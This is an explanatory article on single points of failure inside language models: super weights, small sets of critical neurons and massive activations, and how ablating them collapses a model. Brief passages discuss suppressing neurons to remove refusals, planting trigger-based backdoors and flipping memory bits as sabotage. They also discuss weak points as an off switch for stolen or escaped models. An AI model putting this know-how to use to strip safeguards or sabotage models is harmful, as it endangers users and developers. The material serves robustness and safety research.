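# Single points of failure inside neural networks: shutdown, sabotage and redundancy

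## What a single point of failure in a network is

A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops a whole system from working. Electropedia's entry *single-point failure* (2015), part of the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the resulting event as a "system failure caused by the failure of only one of its constituent items".

Some neural networks have single points of failure. A large language model, the sort of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes its answers from billions of numbers learned in training. Removing just one of these numbers has no noticeable effect in most cases, but a few are exceptions. Researchers at Apple found that removing one number, which they call a super weight, leaves the model Llama-7B unable to produce meaningful text. Other researchers have found small groups of components that a single behaviour,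 such as refusing harmful requests, depends on.

A safety engineer would call a single point of failure a defect and try to design it out. The people responsible for an AI system might also see it as an off switch, and an attacker might see it as an easy way to wreck the model or remove its safeguards. Whether those responsible or attackers gain more depends on how the model fails when the part stops working, and on who can reach the part.

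### How a transformer predicts the next word

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

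Nearly all large language models are transformers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to about a hundred in large ones. In each layer, the attention half brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "it" in a sentence about a chicken crossing a road can reflect the chicken. The feed-forward half then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, unembedding turns the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

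Neither half of a layer replaces the list it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. The result is a running sum, the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h₀ is the embedding and u₁, u₂ and so on are the updates, the stream after n updates is

h = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

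*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a 32-layer model whose stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the stream is the only channel through which parts of a transformer pass information across layers and positions. Damage therefore spreads easily. A wrong number added early stays in the stream's sum unless a later update cancels it, and every later layer reads that sum.

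A transformer computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The model computes new activations for each input. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's internal output, and its activation is the value it takes on a given piece of text.

The feed-forward half is where many of the weak points turn up, so its arithmetic matters. Leaving out some small constants, the original version computes

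a = ReLU(x W₁), then u = a W₂

Here x is the list of numbers read from the stream, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the first transformer, x had 512 numbers and a had 2,048, so the layer expanded its input across a larger set of neurons and then reduced the result to the stream's size. W₂, which does the reducing, is called the down-projection. Many newer models use a more elaborate first step but keep the down-projection for the same purpose.

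Each number in the update u is a sum of products, one for each neuron in a. Each product is the neuron's activation times one weight from the down-projection. Most of these products are small, so losing one changes little. But when a large activation is multiplied by a large weight, that single product can dominate its coordinate of the stream. It can also affect the other coordinates, because each half of a layer divides all the coordinates by their overall spread before using them, so one huge entry shrinks the rest.

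Researchers also study directions, which are fixed combinations of many activations that represent one feature of the input or planned output. A direction need not correspond to any single neuron. All layers share the same stream, so researchers can measure a direction at one layer and study it across the whole model, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes.

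### Ablation and perplexity

The basic experiment in this field is ablation, which means setting part of a model to zero and running it again to see what it can no longer do. Ablating a weight removes one product from one sum. Ablating a neuron fixes its activation at zero for every input, so it passes nothing on. Ablating a direction removes only the part of the activations that lies along it. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the direction weighs them equally. Ablating it subtracts their average, 3.5, from each, leaving −0.5 and 0.5. Both neurons still work, but whatever their average represented is lost.

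An ablation means little without a comparison, since removing enough of any model will break it. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), zeroing a chosen 0.0072% of the neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct wiped out all its capabilities, whereas zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons typically left a model's accuracy close to normal. Even with a good comparison, ablation shows only that the rest of the network needs a part, not that the part itself produces the lost capability.

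To measure the loss, most studies use perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it) )

Perplexity is the T-th root of the inverse of the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, where T is the number of tokens. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

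A model that assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, about 128,000 for the Llama 3.2 models. Some damaged models have perplexities in the millions, which is worse than random guessing, because they put most of their probability on wrong tokens.

Perplexity has limits as a measure. Scores are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary, though this isn't a problem when comparing one model before and after an ablation. Calling a rise in perplexity a "collapse" also requires a threshold. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tenfold rise, which includes both models that have become much worse and models that can no longer write at all. Perplexity on ordinary text also gives almost no information about whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

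### One part or several

In engineering, a single point of failure is one component whose failure alone is enough to make the whole system fail. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), a post on a blog about embedded software, gives the example of a plane with only one engine. A twin-engine airliner has no single point of failure, at least in its engines, because it can fly and land on one engine if the other fails.

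Fault tree analysis is a method for tracing how component failures combine. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines a minimal cut set as a combination of failures that is enough to bring the system down, none of which could be left out. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member.

By this standard, many weak points in language models are not single points of failure. Qin and colleagues looked for small sets of "critical neurons" that make a model collapse when removed together, and found a set of four neurons in each of two small Llama models. They then zeroed every combination of the four and measured perplexity each time.

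| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Losing any one of the four neurons has a barely measurable effect, and in one case the larger model improved slightly. Losing three does noticeable harm, up to a doubling of perplexity in the 3B model, and losing all four destroys both models. The neurons can therefore partly compensate for one another's loss. The models may have other cut sets, since the experiment covered only combinations of these four neurons.

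The distinction matters a great deal for accidents. If each of four parts has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all four is one in a trillion. But *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA report, warns that a single event can knock out an entire set of backups, and that no amount of redundancy brings the risk below the probability of such an event. A person who can edit the model's weights is a common cause in this sense, because zeroing four known neurons takes them hardly more effort than zeroing one.

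### Three kinds of failure

General collapse is the most obvious way for a model to fail. When Qin and colleagues zeroed seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and asked it for the capital of France, it answered with a string of backslashes. Anyone using the model would notice at once. (The phrase "model collapse" also has an unrelated meaning, the decline of models trained on text that other models wrote.)

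A model can also lose one behaviour and keep the rest. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety behaviour as brittle at the neuron level, so that suppressing a small share of neurons can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The model still writes fluently and answers ordinary questions, though sometimes a little less well, so its users may have no reason to suspect anything. To detect the loss, testers have to test the behaviour directly, usually by sending harmful requests and measuring the share that succeed, called the attack success rate.

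Hidden behaviour is harder still to find, because the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers call this a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers* describes a harmless example, in which the trigger makes the model change language. A harmful trigger might switch off refusals or insert a flaw into computer code. Such a model need not have any missing parts, so searching for a part whose removal breaks it may find nothing. Tests without the trigger will not reveal the behaviour either.

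### Three kinds of access

A company serving a model from its own data centre can change weights and activations while the model is running, but ending the program is simpler and easier to reverse. An internal weak point therefore adds little to the operator's existing means of shutdown. It could still be useful for disabling one dangerous ability while leaving the others in place, which a power switch cannot do. An operator who knows where the weak point is also knows which few numbers most deserve protection.

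A weak point is hardest to use as an off switch when a model has escaped its operator's control, for instance because someone has stolen it, although this is also when an off switch has more appeal. A person who knows which number to delete still cannot delete it without write access to the machine that holds it.

A person with a copy of the weights is in a different position. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and someone could steal those of a closed one. The holder can edit and run the copy at leisure, but the edits affect no other copy. Making the model collapse entirely gains the holder nothing, since they could just delete the file. Removing its refusals is much more useful, because the result is a capable model that will help with harmful tasks. The holder can also plant a backdoor and pass the altered model on to people who take it for the original. The developer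 has no control over any of these copies.

An attacker can disturb a model's memory without having permission to run the model or a copy of it to edit. While a model is running, its weights are stored in memory chips as binary digits, and a fault can flip one from 0 to 1 or back. Some flips are accidents, but attackers can also cause them, for example by running a program of their own on the same machine. Such an attacker can usually make only a few changes and has limited control over where they land, so the number of parts that must fail matters more here than in any other kind of attack. One well-placed fault may ruin a model that depends on a single weight, but if four neurons must fail together, the attacker has to disable all four or find an easier target.

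Apple has published an index of super weights in several openly available models to help researchers compress the models and understand how they work. Operators of those models can use the index to decide which weights to guard. Attackers can also use it to find targets, but they still need a way to change the weights.

Ordinary users have none of these kinds of access. They can only send text to a model and read its output, so they cannot zero a weight. But if someone with access to the weights has planted a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger can set it off with a prompt.

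## Weights and neurons whose removal collapses a language model

Researchers discovered how much one weight can matter while working on compression. Engineers shrink a language model by storing its weights less precisely, and they already knew that a small share of unusually large weights, sometimes as little as 0.01% of the total, has to stay exact. In a model with billions of weights, that is still hundreds of thousands. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that in some models, one of these weights matters more than thousands of the others combined.

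### One weight in Llama-7B

Llama-7B is an open-weight model from Meta with about seven billion weights. Yu and colleagues set only its super weight to zero and ran the model on seven standard tests, most of them multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. For comparison, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

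| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | about 50% | 721 |

Removing the super weight halved the model's accuracy, while removing 7,000 large weights lowered it by less than one percentage point. The paper's abstract describes a slightly larger effect, with perplexity rising by three orders of magnitude and accuracy no better than guessing. In Llama-7B, perplexity rose about 214-fold, and guessing would have averaged about 30% accuracy.

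The damaged model still produces gibberish. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the", raised that of a full stop about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold, and made words that carry meaning less likely.

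The super weight is in a down-projection near the start of the network. It multiplies an activation that is already fairly large, producing a massive activation, which is far larger than the others and appears in the same place for almost any input. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the massive activation stays there at the same size until the end of the network. Zeroing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%.

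To find out how much of the damage comes from losing this activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight again but restored the activation. Accuracy rose from 35.1% to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the published scores after this repair match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which could be a copying error. On the other five tests combined, the repair recovered only about 31% of the loss. On either figure, restoring the activation would still leave a badly damaged model, because more than half of the damage reaches the output by some other route, perhaps because the same weight also takes part in processing every other token.

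The model does not depend on the weight's exact value, however. Enlarging the super weight by the factor that worked best raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 70.5%, and three other models also improved very slightly.

Two earlier compression methods from other groups indirectly support the finding, because both protected super weights before anyone had identified them. AWQ automatically enlarges important weights before rounding them, and Yu and colleagues found that it multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of values at full precision, and these always included the super weights.

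Llama-7B has a clear single point of failure, but many models have more than one super weight. Of the nine models in the paper's directory, four have one super weight and the others have between two and six. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini has the most. The super weights in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B stayed in the same places after the models were trained further to follow instructions.

### Small groups of critical neurons

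Qin and colleagues looked for weak points among neurons instead of weights in 21 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Zeroing a neuron is a blunter kind of damage than zeroing one weight. In outline, they ranked each model's neurons by how strongly each reacts to disturbances in the input, then zeroed them from the top of the ranking until perplexity had risen tenfold. The neurons they found cluster in the first and last layers, and most are in down-projections, as super weights are.

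The number of neurons needed shows no steady trend with size. The widest range of sizes in the study comes from Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Qwen2.5 model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| 1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| 3B | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
| 7B | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| 14B | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
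| 32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| 72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

The smallest and largest models each collapse after losing three neurons, and the second largest collapses after losing 45. The number also varies irregularly with size in other families. Google's Gemma-7B collapses after losing three neurons and the smaller Gemma-2B after nine, while Llama-3.3-70B collapses after seven and Llama-3.2-1B after four. The conference slides by Qin and colleagues give a range of 3 to 10 neurons, but 6 of the 21 models in their table collapse only after losing more than 10.

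These counts don't show how badly each model fails. The damaged 32B model has a perplexity of 101, which is severe but far below the 72B model's 22,400. When Qin and colleagues raised their threshold from a tenfold to a hundredfold increase in perplexity, they searched past 1,000 neurons in the 32B model without reaching it. Gemma-7B needed only three neurons at every threshold they tried.

Gemma-7B also had the study's largest perplexity increase, from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, or 20 orders of magnitude. The abstract mentions this increase in the same sentence as the collapse of a 72B model, so readers could easily attribute it to that model. The 72B model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, or three orders of magnitude. Both models produce nonsense, so the difference hardly matters to a user.

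The counts are best read as upper limits. The search adds neurons in order of rank without testing whether the earlier ones are still needed, so some of the 45 neurons in the 32B model may contribute nothing to the collapse. Qin and colleagues tested every subset only in two small Llama models. A different ranking might also yield a smaller set.

They also zeroed neurons in other parts of the network to test whether any large removal would cause a collapse. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in the earlier steps of the feed-forward half raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307. Zeroing four neurons in the right place did thousands of times more damage. The paper calls the damage from the 1,000 neurons mild, although a 17-fold rise would count as a collapse under its own tenfold threshold.

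### What "single" means when four neurons fail together

None of Llama-3.2-1B's four critical neurons is a single point of failure. Removing any three of them leaves perplexity below 25, but removing all four raises it to about 1.6 million, as the earlier table of combinations shows.

If the four neurons did separate jobs, their effects should roughly multiply. Removed one at a time, they raise perplexity by 3.1%, 2.2%, 2.8% and 1.1%, so removing all four should give

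17.9 × 1.031 × 1.022 × 1.028 × 1.011 ≈ 19.6

The measured value is about 80,000 times higher. Removing any one of the four neurons from the intact model raises perplexity by about 3% at most, but removing the same neuron after the other three raises it more than 60,000-fold. The neurons' functions must therefore overlap, and any one of them is enough to keep the model writing.

None of these four neurons is a single point of failure in the intact model, but each becomes one once the other three have failed. An inspector who zeroed them one at a time would conclude that all four were unimportant. If accidental faults disabled three of them, the model's users might not notice a change in its writing, but losing the fourth would make the model collapse.

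The same abrupt change appears in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its R1 model. Qin and colleagues asked it for the capital of France as they removed its three critical neurons one by one. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after the first removal and 46% after the second, still the highest of any token. After the third, it fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens were more likely.

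Weakening the neurons instead of removing them also shows a threshold. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations of all seven critical neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Cutting them to 30% of normal strength raised it to 2,194, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their sign at full strength raised it only to 25.8. This suggests that the later layers depend mainly on the size of these activations and much less on their sign.

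The weak points also stay the same across input texts and related models. In the DeepSeek model, the search found the same three neurons with 16 texts in five languages. Removing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B also collapses two earlier models in the series, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, raising their perplexity from a little over 4 to more than 20 million. Developers often build new models by further training an existing one, so a weak point in a popular base model is likely to exist in many models built from it.

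### The 2026 replication

Researchers at Amazon Web Services ran the first large check on the super weight study. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights from the published directory in five models. They measured perplexity and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of four-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

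| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity becomes infinite when a model gives a correct token a probability that is zero or too small for the computer to store. All five models collapsed by this measure, which confirms the central finding of Yu and colleagues.

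The researchers had no published directory for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B, so they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each model. Perplexity barely changed, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of its original value. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Llama-7B can lose weights larger than its super weight without much harm, so the same procedure could have missed its super weight too. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), yet removing them did nothing. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a weight's size is not enough to identify it as a super weight.

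Yu and colleagues had instead looked for the massive activation that a super weight produces and traced it back to the weight. The replication did not apply this method to the five models that did not collapse, so it remains unknown whether those models have super weights.

Other evidence shows that at least some of these models have small weak points. Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons each in the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and eleven in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) ranked weights by a score that combines a weight's size with how sensitive the model's errors are to changes in it. Zeroing about 1,500 top-ranked weights in Llama-3.2-3B, or one in every two million, brought its scores on most of their tests close to zero. Zeroing weights ranked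 by size alone or by sensitivity alone did much less damage. Removing two large weights without effect is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, although none of these results shows that any of the five models depends on a single weight.

Searching by activation can also flag weights that aren't critical, so candidates have to be tested by removing them. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the blog of the company Ceramic AI, used the method on several mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. The search found candidates in all of them, but in most cases zeroing the candidates did no noticeable harm. Some of the activation spikes appeared only with one particular prompt and vanished when Wesel averaged over 100 varied ones. Subramanian and colleagues found more consistency in OLMo-1B, where nine weights produced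 the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples they tried. But the published directory lists only two super weights for that model, so a weight that reliably produces a large spike may still not be critical.

In their replication, Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether training important weights could improve a model. When they trained only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell to chance. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same down-projections, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2%. They ran the random comparison only once, and most of the highest-ranked weights cannot be super weights in the original sense, since OLMo-1B has only two of those. Still, the result suggests that the weights that can most damage a model may be poor choices for training it.

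### Abilities that survive the collapse

OLMo-7B stands out in the replication because it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, even though its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, a factor nearly 20% larger than OLMo-1B's. Its accuracy on Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, fell only from 67.5% to 62.3%.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's greater capacity. But Mistral-7B is about the same size and Llama-3-8B is slightly larger, and both fell to guessing level on the science questions. Another possible explanation is that the experiment zeroed only two weights in OLMo-7B, while the directory lists four. Zeroing all four might have lowered its accuracy too, but nobody has reported trying it.

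A model can pass this test without being able to write, because the researchers only compare the probabilities it assigns to the four possible answers and count the most probable one as its choice. Suppose an intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.1. If the damage makes both ten thousand times less likely, they fall to 0.00004 and 0.00001. The model would now almost never write either answer, but the right one is still more probable, so the researchers mark it correct.

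The original study contains the same contrast, though averaging scores across tasks hides it. On LAMBADA, where Llama-7B must predict the missing last word of a passage, removing the super weight cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0.5%. On PIQA, where the model only has to choose between two descriptions of an everyday task, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 59.9%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Wesel saw it too in a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the only model in that sample that collapsed. Without its super weights, Qwen3 answered ordinary questions with strings of asterisks or the same word over and over. Yet it did better than guessing on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. To score those answers, Wesel compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Wesel suggests that the model may still be doing some of the relevant computation even though it can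 no longer produce the right next token. At normal settings, the damaged model often ended its message before writing anything, which a user could easily mistake for a software fault.

How researchers score a test can also make a collapse look more complete than it is. Qin and colleagues gave seven tests to three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, and every score was exactly zero after they removed the critical neurons. One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, offers four answers per question, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but could still name a letter would score about 25%. A score of zero means that the models produced no usable answer. On another test, MMLU-Pro, the researchers accepted a reply only if it used the exact phrase "The answer is" followed by a letter in brackets, and on several others they automatically failed incoherent text. Qin and colleagues argue that removing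 the neurons is more destructive than removing super weights because it causes a complete loss of language ability, whereas removing super weights only reduces accuracy, but some of that difference may come from the scoring.

Collapse can also be less obvious. When Datta and colleagues removed 8,000 weights from the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, the model in one case responded to a short arithmetic problem by repeating the name "Greg" endlessly. In another case, it wrote fluent sentences but divided $20 among three people instead of four. A saboteur might prefer the second kind of failure because it looks like an ordinary mistake.

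Shutting a model down by destroying its ability to write coherent text makes it useless as a chatbot or as an agent that writes its own instructions, but does not necessarily erase what it has learned. Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities could still use a damaged OLMo-7B to choose among prepared answers, and many of the choices would be correct.

The damage is also easy to repair. Anyone with an intact copy of the model can restore the missing weight from it. Repair is possible even without the original value. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a known super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to compensate, which recovered around 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the compensation over many numbers instead of recreating the missing weight. This was one experiment on a small model, but it means that deleting a super weight is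 unlikely to keep a model out of use for long if its holder can retrain a small part of it.

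## Why training makes a few weights and activations so important

Deleting a super weight does damage partly because it removes the massive activation that the weight produces. Researchers now know in some detail how massive activations form and how later layers use them, but they disagree about why training produces them and whether a capable model needs them. The answers affect whether developers could remove this weak point or keep it on purpose.

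### How an early layer creates a massive activation

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, a few coordinates of the residual stream become very large in one or two early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle of the network and return to normal near the end.

Most of the jump comes from the feed-forward half of the layer, which in these models computes

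a = SiLU(x W_gate) × (x W_up), then u = a W_down

Here x is the normalised input, the three Ws are tables of weights, and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Each neuron in a is therefore a product of two sums over the same input. In the neurons responsible for the jump, the two sets of weights are nearly proportional, so the neuron in effect squares one sum, and doubling that sum quadruples its activation. Super weights are unusually large weights in the down-projection that multiply this activation and add the result to one coordinate of the stream.

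The jump happens only when the input closely matches a particular pattern, and the first token of a text nearly always does. Attention at the first position has no earlier tokens to use, so it performs the same calculation in every text, and the result fits the pattern. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position, and more than 98% produced massive activations in every model they tested. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them.

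The residual stream then carries the massive activation forward. The middle layers' updates to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so they barely change it. One or a few late layers cancel it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

### How it acts as a constant

Each half of a layer normalises the stream before using it:

norm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of the whole list. Suppose a stream has four coordinates and holds (1000, 1, −2, 3) at one token and (1000, −3, 2, 1) at another. Normalisation turns both into almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). The differences between the tokens nearly vanish, and any later layer that multiplies this list by its weights gets about the same answer whatever the text says.

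A massive activation therefore works as a bias, a constant that enters a calculation regardless of the input. Sun and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters". If this is right, a model should depend on the activation's usual value but not on its small variations from text to text. Zeroing massive activations does badly damage a model, whereas fixing them at their average over many texts hardly changes it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024).

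### Why attention heads need a sink

The attention half of a layer contains many heads. Each head scores the tokens up to the current one, converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, and adds up information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. The weights must sum to one, so a head cannot ignore every token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains that when no token has useful information for the head, the surplus weight collects on a token with little content. This is usually the first token, the only one available at every position. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

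If a head gives five tokens equal scores, each gets a weight of 20%, and the head blends all five into its output. If the first token's score is higher by 8, its weight rises to 99.9%. Heads usually take very little information from a sink token, so the head then adds almost nothing to the stream. Massive activations make the first token look nearly the same in every text, so a head can easily learn to score it highly whatever follows.

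Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the connection between the massive activation and attention to the first token in Llama-3-8B. They removed only the update that the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. Normally, between 85% and 100% of heads in the affected layers give that token more than 30% of their attention on average. After the removal, none did. The massive activation also disappeared. The norm (overall size) of the first token's activations fell from hundreds of times that of other tokens to at most twice.

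Llama-3-8B therefore depends on one update to one token for both effects. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in several stages, and removing any single stage had only a partial effect.

The ablation shows what a trained model relies on, but not whether a model could learn to form sinks without massive activations. Later experiments found that many can.

### Disagreements about the origin

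The 2026 accounts attribute massive activations in standard language models mainly to early feed-forward computation, but they differ on the details. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace these activations to one layer per model, where the normalisation step and the feed-forward half jointly amplify the first token. Sun and colleagues list two such layers for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the difference may depend on whether researchers count a smaller second jump in activation size.

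Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute Sun and colleagues' account of how the jump starts. That derivation assumes that SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged, which Mao and colleagues found approximately true in only one of six models. They attribute the jump to a single coordinate of the feed-forward input. In Llama-3.2-1B, that coordinate was 8.8 for the first token in one example, while all the others were below 2 in absolute value. When they gave the layer random inputs, massive activations appeared only if the largest value was in that coordinate. Nearly all of the resulting output passed through one neuron. In this model, the concentration therefore starts before the down-projection, which contains the super weights.

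A larger disagreement concerns cause and effect. The Llama ablation suggests that massive activations create sinks, whereas Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that during training, sinks create the pressure that produces massive activations. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the model's error. Attention passes gradients backwards in the same proportions as it passes information forwards:

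gradient at token s = Σ (attention from token t to s) × (gradient at t)

The gradient for the information that a head takes from token s is a sum over s and all later tokens, so a sink token receives gradients from much of the text. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalisation divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the size of the token's activations, so a massive activation reduces the sink token's unusually large gradient.

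The two accounts are compatible if sinks help massive activations grow during training and the finished model then relies on those activations to maintain the sinks.

### How massive activations grow in training

In the Pythia models, which come with copies saved throughout training, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw massive activations and attention sinks emerge together around step 1,000 of 143,000. Which coordinates carry the massive activations is a matter of chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds and found that no two shared any of their three largest coordinates.

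In the most closely tracked version, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already in the lead by about training step 4,000, but they did not yet dominate. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the first token's total squared activation rose from 55% to 99%, while most of the other large coordinates shrank.

At step 16,000, zeroing any one of the three lowered attention to the sink by at most 1.5 percentage points. Zeroing all three lowered it by 8 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B show the same pattern more strongly.

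Training settings also affect the size of massive activations. One is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of the massive activation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4. So at least some of the extreme size brings no visible benefit.

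### Whether capable models need them

Finished models depend on massive activations. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT model, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%. Zeroing four random ones had almost no effect. They also found massive activations in image classifiers that are not transformers, and these activations grew as the classifiers became more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in the input. They attribute this to a large constant keeping internal values away from the thresholds at which neurons switch on or off, so that a small disturbance flips fewer neurons. Removing massive activations might therefore make a model easier to fool. But zeroing them in a finished model is weak evidence for this, because a model trained without them could become robust in some other way.

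In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that models use very large activations to control the scale of the rest, because normalisation shrinks all other coordinates when one is huge. When they capped activations at 100 in a 2-billion-parameter model, training failed. With a gate added to the attention heads, the same kind of model trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its final error was only slightly higher. The model seems to need a way to adjust scale, and massive activations provide one if the design has no better mechanism.

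Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reaches a stronger conclusion. Vemula gave small models a separate, protected stream for their final answers, so that they would not need massive activations to keep a value stable in a crowded stream. The models rebuilt a smaller outlier in the protected stream, which Vemula takes as a sign that the outlier is useful. But in the larger size tested, 290 million parameters, adding extra normalisation inside attention removed the outlier's concentration on the first token and left perplexity about the same, so models may tend to rebuild the outlier without strictly needing it.

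### Designs that prevent massive activations

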